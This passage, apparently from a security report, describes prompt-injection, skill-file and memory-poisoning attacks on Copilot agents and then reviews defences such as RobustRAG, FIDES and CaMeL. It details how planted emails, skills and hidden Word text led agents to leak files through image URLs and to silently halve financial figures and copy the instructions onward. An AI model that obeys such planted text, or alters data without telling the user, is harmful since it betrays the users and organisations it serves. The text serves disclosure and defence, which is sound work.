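The experiments on false documents started with the planted text already in the knowledge base. Researchers who attack a real product have to plant the text themselves and then get past the maker's safeguards. Several have done this to Microsoft 365 Copilot, mostly with documents that gave the agent instructions rather than false facts.

### Emails that made Copilot leak company data

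Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that required only an email to an employee, from any address (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Copilot searches mail as well as files, so a stranger's email could enter the context beside internal documents. The email contained instructions that led the model to put private information into the web address of an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker's server.

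"Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to open the email or click a link. The attack still required her to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email, the same condition as in the poisoning experiments. In Aim Labs' test, questions on various topics retrieved it, but Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Permission checks didn't prevent it, because Copilot was reading files that the employee was allowed to open. Fixing the permissions on overshared files would have reduced what could leak, but a company with perfect permissions would still have been vulnerable.

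The programmer Simon Willison, who linked to the report in a post of the same title, calls the three conditions for such leaks the "lethal trifecta": the system has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and has some way to send data out. In the Embrace The Red post *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger points out that Copilot meets the first two by default, since it reads both company files and incoming mail. For Copilot to keep reading both safely, its maker has to block the ways it could send data out.

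The same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, later found three more ways out of Copilot and named them ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the team published its report on 3 December 2026. Each attack again began with an email and could reach whatever the employee's permissions allowed:

| How the data left | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|
| Copilot put it in the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the image | 15 November 2026 |
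| Copilot put it in a web address inside a new file, and a Microsoft background service visited the address | 11 November 2026 |
| Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs, sent it directly | 17 September 2026 |

The second method worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the data could leave even after the chat had ended. The third method contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which said the code interpreter's sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic.

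### Skill files that made agents leak documents

An attacker can also use a file that the user herself adds to the workspace. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, demonstrates this on Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks with the user's Microsoft permissions. PromptArmor, which monitors the risks of AI products for companies, put five lines of malicious instructions into an 81-line skill file. A test user uploaded the file, as people do with skills they find online, and later asked the agent to review her week's work.

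The request triggered the skill. The agent collected links that let anyone who had them download her recent files, and sent her a Teams message with the links embedded in the addresses of external images. When she opened the message, Teams loaded the images, which sent the links to the attacker's server. The attacker could then download the files.

Microsoft's documentation said that Cowork asks for permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor found that it didn't ask when the recipient was the user, presumably because such messages seem harmless. The agent's activity log showed that it had posted a message but not what the message contained, and in a scheduled task the user wouldn't be present to see the log.

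The attack worked in all five trials. Five trials are few, since an attack with a true success rate of 55% would also succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time:

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

The result also assumes that the user has already uploaded the skill. It does not estimate how many users would.

The more thoroughly an agent searches for documents, the more it can leak to an attacker who controls it. PromptArmor first let the product choose between Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, then selected Opus 4.7 directly with the same skill file. Opus, the more capable model, searched more thoroughly and leaked additional files, including every document from the user's earlier Cowork sessions that week.

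This attack exploited a weakness that let a stranger's text into a place reserved for instructions. Agents are supposed to follow skill files, so unlike EchoLeak, the attack did not depend on the model mistaking information for an instruction. Cowork loads skills automatically from a folder in the user's OneDrive, and administrators have little oversight of them.

PromptArmor describes the problem as a risk of the product's design rather than a specific bug, and says it published the attack to inform users. Its report includes no reply from Microsoft. The company had separately reported another flaw, which let data leave Cowork's sandbox directly. Administrators can stop the agent from creating the links by blocking file downloads from a SharePoint site, but employees then can't print or sync the site's files or open them in Word and Excel.

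Agents from other makers have had similar faults. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, its agent for everyday office work. Hidden instructions led the agent to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Restricting the agent to Anthropic's servers would not have stopped this, because the attacker was also using Anthropic's service. PromptArmor attributes the leak to a known flaw in Claude's code environment that Anthropic had not fixed.

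### A Word document that corrupted the next report

The attacks described so far copied information out of the workspace but did not change its files. On 28 July 2026, the security researcher Håkon Måløy published a test showing that a document could also make Copilot write false figures into new company files and pass on the instructions that caused the error. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes the test.

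The attack began with a market analysis that contained hidden instructions. When a user asked Copilot in Word to draft a first-quarter report, Copilot used the analysis as a source and halved every financial figure in the report. It also copied the hidden instructions into the new file in white, eight-point text. It did not tell the user about either change.

The model can read white text on a white page even though a person can't see it. According to Måløy, Word removes colour and font size before passing a document's text to the model, so a hidden sentence reaches it in the same format as the rest of the text.

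The user did not have to select the malicious file. For one draft, Copilot can use up to 20 files, emails and meetings that a component called Work IQ selects as relevant. In Måløy's test, Copilot searched OneDrive and included the market analysis even though it was outside the folder with the other sources. CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self-propagating worm-like attack* notes that his earlier research had covered attacks on a single interaction. In this attack, the finished report could carry the malicious instructions into another interaction.

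To test the second step, Måløy then removed the original analysis and attached only the first-quarter report to a request for a second-quarter draft. Copilot halved the new figures too and appended the instructions again.

#### Why the false figures are hard to notice

An invented example shows what a reader would see. Suppose revenue was 8 million euros in the first quarter and 9 million in the second. If Copilot halves both figures in the same draft, the report shows 4 million and 4.5 million. The growth rate calculated from them is still correct:

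(4.5 − 4) / 4 = (9 − 8) / 8 = 12.5%

Halving every amount in a report also keeps its totals and profit margins consistent, so a reviewer would have to compare the numbers with the accounts to notice the change.

The error might become more obvious when a figure passes from one report to the next. If Copilot takes the first-quarter revenue from the corrupted report and halves it again, the new draft shows 2 million beside 4.5 million for the second quarter, an implausible growth rate of 125%. A figure x that passes through n such drafts becomes

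x / 2ⁿ

The Hacker News does not say whether any figure in the test was halved twice. A real attacker could make a subtler change, such as altering one number in a forecast.

#### How the copy breaks provenance

The market analysis came from outside the company, so a cautious employee or a filter might have treated it as untrusted. The first-quarter report looks more trustworthy because an employee created it with the company's software and saved it in the company's storage. By the next draft, the original analysis may no longer be in the context, in which case nothing there shows that outside text influenced the report. Måløy argues that this makes the manipulation harder to trace.

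As the previous section described, a forgery added through a compromised account appears to come from a trusted colleague. Måløy's attack has the same effect without compromising an account. A record of the file's author would be accurate but misleading. To trace the error, an investigator would need a record of the sources Copilot read for each draft and would have to follow it back through every earlier report.

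Deleting the market analysis would not repair the damage, because the report also contains the hidden instructions. Deleting them from the report would stop them from affecting further drafts, but the halved figures would remain. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would not detect these false figures.

The attack also works without sending data out, so blocking the leaks in EchoLeak and ReLeak would not prevent it. It only requires an agent that reads untrusted text and writes files that someone will use again.

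#### Why it needs a user at each step

Willison's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) describes the attack as a full self-replicating worm. The attack copies itself as a worm does, but unlike many computer worms, it can't spread without a person's help. An infected Word file does nothing until someone uses Copilot to draft or edit a document with that file in the model's context, either because the user attached it or because Work IQ selected it.

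How far such an attack would spread therefore depends on how people work. Let m be the average number of later drafts in which an infected file enters the context, and p the chance that Copilot copies the instructions each time. Each infected file then produces on average

R = m × p

new ones. If R is above 1, the number of infected files tends to grow, and if it is below 1, the spread tends to die out. Files that nobody reuses have an m of zero, but a quarterly report or a template could have a high one. Måløy's test showed that the copying worked twice in succession, and it provides no estimate of m or p for a real company.

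He recommends checking documents before attaching them and checking Copilot's output before anyone reuses it. The second check is more useful when Copilot chooses the sources itself, since the user may not know which documents to inspect until the draft is finished.

### Repairs and what they left open

Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim Labs reported it, so customers had nothing to install. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. The ReLeak team reported three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft had patched all of them by 15 November.

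The Word attack was harder to repair. Måløy reported it 144 days before publication, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026. Microsoft's first mitigation blocked the original wording of the hidden instructions, and its second upgraded Copilot to GPT-5.5. Måløy says the whole attack worked the next day on GPT-5.6 with modified instructions, and that attacks of this kind still worked on 28 July. The Hacker News found no separate Microsoft advisory on the problem and no entry in the public catalogues of security flaws.

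Cato's researchers say "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes their explanation that "attacker-controlled content can still become instructions an assistant obeys". Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the researchers' findings support it, since they used an email to take control of Copilot both before and after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak.

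Microsoft's repairs don't contradict the researchers' claim. Closing one route for leaking data, or blocking one wording, stops that version of an attack, but it doesn't give the model a reliable way to distinguish a user's request from text in a document. An email may therefore still be able to manipulate Copilot even if EchoLeak no longer works.

Måløy argues that filters cannot fully solve the problem, because a model has to process the attacker's text to decide whether it is malicious. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection". This is a good reason not to expect another language model to be a perfect filter, but one that stops most attempts would still be useful because it would make attacks harder. The argument does not apply to controls outside the model, such as a network rule that blocks an unknown server.

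The disclosures also do not show whether attacks have become harder. Cato's team used AI agents to generate and test many malicious prompts, and such a search can succeed even if most prompts fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, for example, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A successful search therefore does not show that a typical malicious email would have worked. But the low rate would be limited reassurance if an attacker could practise on a copy of the product and send the victim only the version that worked.

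### Instructions planted in saved memory

A malicious document normally affects an agent only while it is in the agent's context. If the document can make the agent save a note, loading it once may be enough, because the agent will read the note in later sessions.

Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a hypothetical case. A user opens a shared document with hidden instructions, and the assistant processes it without doing anything unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant saves the attacker's text to its memory, and the attacker then receives all updates to the user's schedule. By then, the user has little reason to connect the leak with the document.

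Microsoft bases the case study on reports from Rehberger, Måløy and Gal Zror, and credits Rehberger with the first discovery. It calls the scenario simplified and does not describe what each of them found. The case study therefore confirms that Måløy reported a memory problem to Microsoft, but not how his attack worked or how often it succeeded.

The security company Varonis has described three flaws in Microsoft Copilot, which it named CoSnitch. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, one of them allowed a web page to plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions were stored with the user's memories, so changing the password or signing out of every session did not remove them. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft has since patched them.

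Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot now filters text before saving it to memory and checks whether each explicit request to save something matches what the user wants. It also records memory updates in audit logs. Microsoft describes it as a goal to keep a full record of each saved note, from the original document to the note's later effects. Without that record, an administrator could see that a memory had changed but might not be able to tell which document caused the change.

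### Evidence of use outside research

Aim Labs and Cato knew of no customers affected by EchoLeak or ReLeak, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. Måløy's disclosure reports no real attacks either, according to The Hacker News. These statements are evidence against widespread abuse, but the evidence is weaker for the Word attack than for the leaks, because a wrong figure in a report can look like an employee's mistake, while a leak at least sends a request to an outside server.

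Companies have tried to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports on links to AI assistants that its security researchers examined in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember a business favourably, for example as a trusted source. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products.

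Most of these prompts were behind buttons for summarising a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which combined a request for the summary with an instruction to remember the company. Free tools let website owners create such buttons, which probably helped the practice spread.

All the companies were real businesses trying to promote themselves, but the effect could still be serious. In Microsoft's invented example, a finance director clicks such a button on a blog and weeks later asks the assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant recommends the company that planted the memory, and she signs a contract worth millions without knowing why the assistant recommended it.

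Here the planted text arrives as the user's own message, unlike in the Word and email attacks, so a system that treats documents as untrusted but user messages as trusted would let it through. Microsoft lists hidden instructions in documents as another way to plant memories, but all the cases it counted used links.

The figures also show that ordinary companies were trying to influence assistants' memories, but not how many memories they changed. Microsoft does not report how many links it examined, how many people clicked on them or how many assistants saved the instruction. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

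## Designs that limit the harm a document can do

Microsoft's repairs blocked particular wordings and routes, and researchers then found others. Another approach is to assume that documents will sometimes fool the model, and to design the surrounding software to limit the harm. Some of these designs limit how much a few passages can sway an answer, and others limit what an agent can do after reading text from outside.

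### A separate answer from each passage

In an ordinary RAG system, a false passage is in the same prompt as the genuine ones and can affect how the model treats them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which asks the model the question once for each passage and then combines the answers, so a false passage can corrupt only one of those answers.

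The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. Suppose eight passages mention the hotel limit, and six give 140 euros while two give 180. An attacker who replaces one of the six with a forgery takes a vote from 140 and can add one to 180, which narrows the lead by two. If the original lead is L and the attacker replaces m passages, then

lead after the attack ≥ L − 2m

A 6-to-2 lead survives one replacement, because the worst result is 5 to 3. Two replacements could make it 4 to 4, so the answer is no longer guaranteed. The answer is guaranteed only if the lead is more than twice the number of replacements (L > 2m), and this holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

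Xiang and colleagues mainly studied attackers who add passages, pushing the lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the search results. The leading answer is then safe if its lead among the remaining genuine passages is greater than the number of passages added.

A plain vote works for multiple-choice questions, but it would count "140 euros" and "the limit is 140 per night" as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. In the short-answer tests, when all ten passages produced an answer, a keyword had to appear in at least two of the answers, so a word found only in the answer from one false passage would be dropped.

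The tests used small models, including Mistral-7B, and ten web passages per question. On one set of 100 short-answer questions, RobustRAG with Mistral answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever one added passage contained. They could prove this for 71% of questions in multiple-choice tests.

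Attacks on the other questions may still fail, even without a proof that they will. In actual attacks on short-answer and longer writing tasks, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time, while the ordinary system did so 37% to 100% of the time. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

A later design, *PRA-RAG* (2026), combines numerical representations of groups of passages, with a proven limit on how far planted text can shift the result. The reported attack success rate was as low as 1%, with little loss of accuracy when there was no attack. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCollaRAG, which instead scores the credibility of sources. A good score could give one reliable document more weight than several forgeries, but an outdated policy from a credible source could also score well.

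### When the majority is wrong

The voting bound protects the leading answer whether or not it is right. If the vote is 5 to 1 for old copies of the travel policy over the 2026 version, an attacker can't change the result by replacing one passage. An employee who corrects one of the old copies can't change it either, because the old policy still wins 4 to 2.

RobustRAG also does not use dates or search rankings, because attackers can manipulate them. In a workspace full of old copies, removing duplicates before the vote would probably help more than a stronger voting rule.

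Voting also does little to protect the many company facts that appear in only one current document. If the other passages produce "I don't know", RobustRAG lowers its keyword threshold and can still answer. But one forged passage makes the vote 1 to 1. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone unless the useful ones outnumbered the malicious ones.

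Some questions also require reading several passages together. In the earlier example of finding everyone who reviewed a requirements document, the Slack thread and the meeting transcript each contained part of the list. RobustRAG can group passages so that they are read together. In one test, groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy. But ten passages then make only four groups, and one false passage can corrupt a whole group. Xiang and colleagues leave questions that combine evidence from several passages to future work.

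### Checking an action against the source of the text

An agent that can send files also needs limits on its actions. Information-flow control, an established method in computer security, labels data by origin and permitted use and checks the labels before an action. Two systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, apply this method to agents.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and can also record who may read it. Data derived from several sources is trusted only if all of them are. Similarly, only people who may read every source may read the result:

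readers(x and y combined) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

To see how this works, suppose an employee asks an agent to read a supplier's latest email and then send the supplier a product specification. The email contains a hidden instruction to share a file of discount agreements with another address. With labels added to an ordinary agent, the run would go like this:

1. The employee's request is trusted, so the context starts as trusted.
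2. The agent opens the email. Its text is untrusted, so the context becomes untrusted.
3. The model follows the hidden instruction and tries to share the discount agreements.
4. The software checks the rule for file sharing, which requires a trusted context, and blocks the action.

The rule stops the agent from sending the file even if the model is completely fooled. But it would also stop the agent from sending the specification, which the employee did want sent.

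FIDES avoids this by hiding the email from the model that plans the work. It stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted. The planning model can then choose the specification and the supplier based on the employee's request. If the agent has to summarise the email, a second model without access to tools reads it and puts the summary in another variable.

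CaMeL also separates planning from reading. Its planning model turns the user's request into a short program (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The software that runs the program records the source and permitted readers of each value. Text in an email can change a value that a second model extracts, but it cannot add a step to the program.

A changed value can still be dangerous. Suppose the employee instead asks the agent to send whichever file the supplier requests, and the second model reads the email and returns the name of the discount file. The file-sharing rule that Costa and colleagues used in their tests checks whether the decision to share was made in a trusted context, but not where the file name came from, so it would allow the agent to send the discount file. A stricter rule could require the file name to come from a trusted source, but it would also block an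 honest request for the specification.

Newer designs check values more closely. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, examines the whole plan before the agent uses any tool. If the plan takes a recipient's address from chat messages, for example, CaMeLoT can reject it before anything needs undoing. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking whether the user's request authorises each sensitive value, such as a recipient. This check also covers wrong values from trusted material, so it could stop an agent from using an address in an outdated contact list if the user had not authorised it.

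### What the restrictions cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. When the agents ran on GPT-4o without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules switched on, no attacks succeeded against either agent.

The rules also stopped some legitimate work. The next table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, using the stronger o1 model. The averages give each setting equal weight:

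| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, no rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 79.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84.0% | 44.4% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES had a success rate 16 points higher than the ordinary agent's when both had to obey the rules. But a company that now uses an unrestricted agent would compare the first and last columns, which show success falling by about 23 points.

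A better model might handle the variables with fewer mistakes, but it could not complete tasks the rules forbid. Many banking tasks, for instance, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The researchers classify more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as requiring the agent to see data before it can choose what to do, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

One way to relax the rules is to limit the second model to a yes or no answer about, for example, whether an email contains a meeting request, and let the planning model act on that answer. An attacker could make the answer wrong but could not use it to deliver a new instruction. Costa and colleagues describe this option but did not include it in the tests. Another way is for the software to ask the user to approve an action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*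 (2026) warns that attackers can then try to deceive the user, and that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue.

The count of zero successful attacks also depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from.

Other tests make it harder to tell how much the rules themselves contribute. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a similar system on AgentDojo's 105 Slack attacks, and both resisted every attack even with the rules switched off. Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model was apparently enough there. When *A2M* (2026) tested restrictions inspired by FIDES on another model, attacks with three different goals still succeeded 11% to 23% of the time. The configuration differed from Microsoft's, so the result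 doesn't disprove the original guarantee, but it shows that the guarantee doesn't extend to every system that adopts the general idea.

Even the formal guarantee on confidential data covers only direct flows. If an agent emails a supplier only when a secret budget exceeds one million euros, the email's arrival reveals that the budget is above that amount, even if the email doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would rule out too many useful actions.

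### False figures in a permitted report

These restrictions can also fail to stop a false statement. Suppose the employee asks the agent to summarise an outside market analysis and send the summary to her manager. The analysis contains a hidden instruction to halve every figure, as in the attack on Copilot in Word. The second model reads the analysis and writes a summary that gives revenue as 4 million euros instead of 8 million. The planning model has only a variable that stands for the summary, and it sends the summary to the manager.

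Every check passes because the employee requested the action, the manager is allowed to read the material, and the decision to send it came from a trusted context. A rule requiring the summary itself to be trusted would block the false figure, but it would also block every other summary of an outside document.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap. One AgentDojo attack tries to make a travel assistant recommend a particular place, and they did not count it as a real success because it changes only the text of the answer. Such attacks are also outside CaMeL's aims, according to *Adaptive Evaluation*.

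Restricting the format of the second model's output helps against injected instructions but not against false data. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) assumes that an attacker can make this model return any value of the requested type. If the planning model asks for a number, the attacker can't return a command to send a file, but can return 4 million when the correct number is 8 million.

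*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) shows how easily planted text can reach a report. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of long Reddit threads and tested three systems that search the web and write reports. The planted text made up at most 3.9% of everything retrieved, but when a system retrieved it, it appeared in the report 30% to 53% of the time. A rule limiting the agents' actions would have had little to block, because writing the report was the task.

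Such a system has an even harder time stopping an outdated document, because the document contains no attack and comes from a trusted source. Instruction files have the same problem. If a company labels AGENTS.md untrusted, the agent may be unable to act on a useful build command, but labeling it trusted lets outdated commands through too.

### Provenance records

A label can help even if it doesn't block anything. Costa and colleagues suggest showing the user which parts of an answer came from untrusted text. In the Word attack, if Copilot had stored an untrusted label with the first-quarter report, anyone who used it for the next quarter could have seen that outside text had influenced it. The label would have to stay with the file whenever someone copied or edited it in another program.

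The influence of untrusted text is harder to trace once a model has reworded the text or saved it as a note. Cai and Wen (2026, *Ghost in the Agent*) built a tool for these cases and tested it on 400 scenarios, where it traced influence substantially better than a system modelled on FIDES. The tool works on records of completed runs, so it can help an investigator find the cause of an error but can't prevent it.

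Labels also become less useful as they spread. If 5% of a company's files are untrusted and a report draws on 20 files picked at random, the chance that at least one is untrusted is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Most reports would then carry a warning, and employees might stop paying attention to it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this problem "label explosion". The paper suggests that documents signed by an authenticated author could qualify for looser rules. A signature would help identify a forgery, but the 2023 travel policy would also have a valid signature.

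Blocking actions based on provenance can also interrupt ordinary work. *AGATE* (2026) tested such checks in 11 file-processing scenarios, and they blocked at least one action in six. Of the eight blocked actions, five involved legitimate reuse of a file's content, two came from mistaken matches between file names, and only one was a transfer that the rule was meant to catch. This is a small test of one system, but reusing text from other files is a large part of office work.

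### Controls on who may write

A company can also limit who can add or change the documents an agent reads. It could let only the travel team edit a folder of current policies, and have the agent use only that folder for questions about spending limits. A forged policy elsewhere on the shared drive would then not reach the agent. An attacker would need access to a travel team account, or to an agent with permission to edit the folder.

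In the earlier formula for poisoning, this lowers the chance that an attacker can plant a document. Xu and colleagues place four defences at this stage. Two use provenance to control or verify what enters the knowledge base and supports an answer. The other two trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, so that someone can remove them.

Restricting who can edit documents makes forgery harder, but it can also leave outdated documents in place for longer. If the one folder a company tells its agent to trust still gives last year's hotel limit, an employee who notices can no longer correct it herself. The agent will keep giving the old figure until someone on the travel team updates it.
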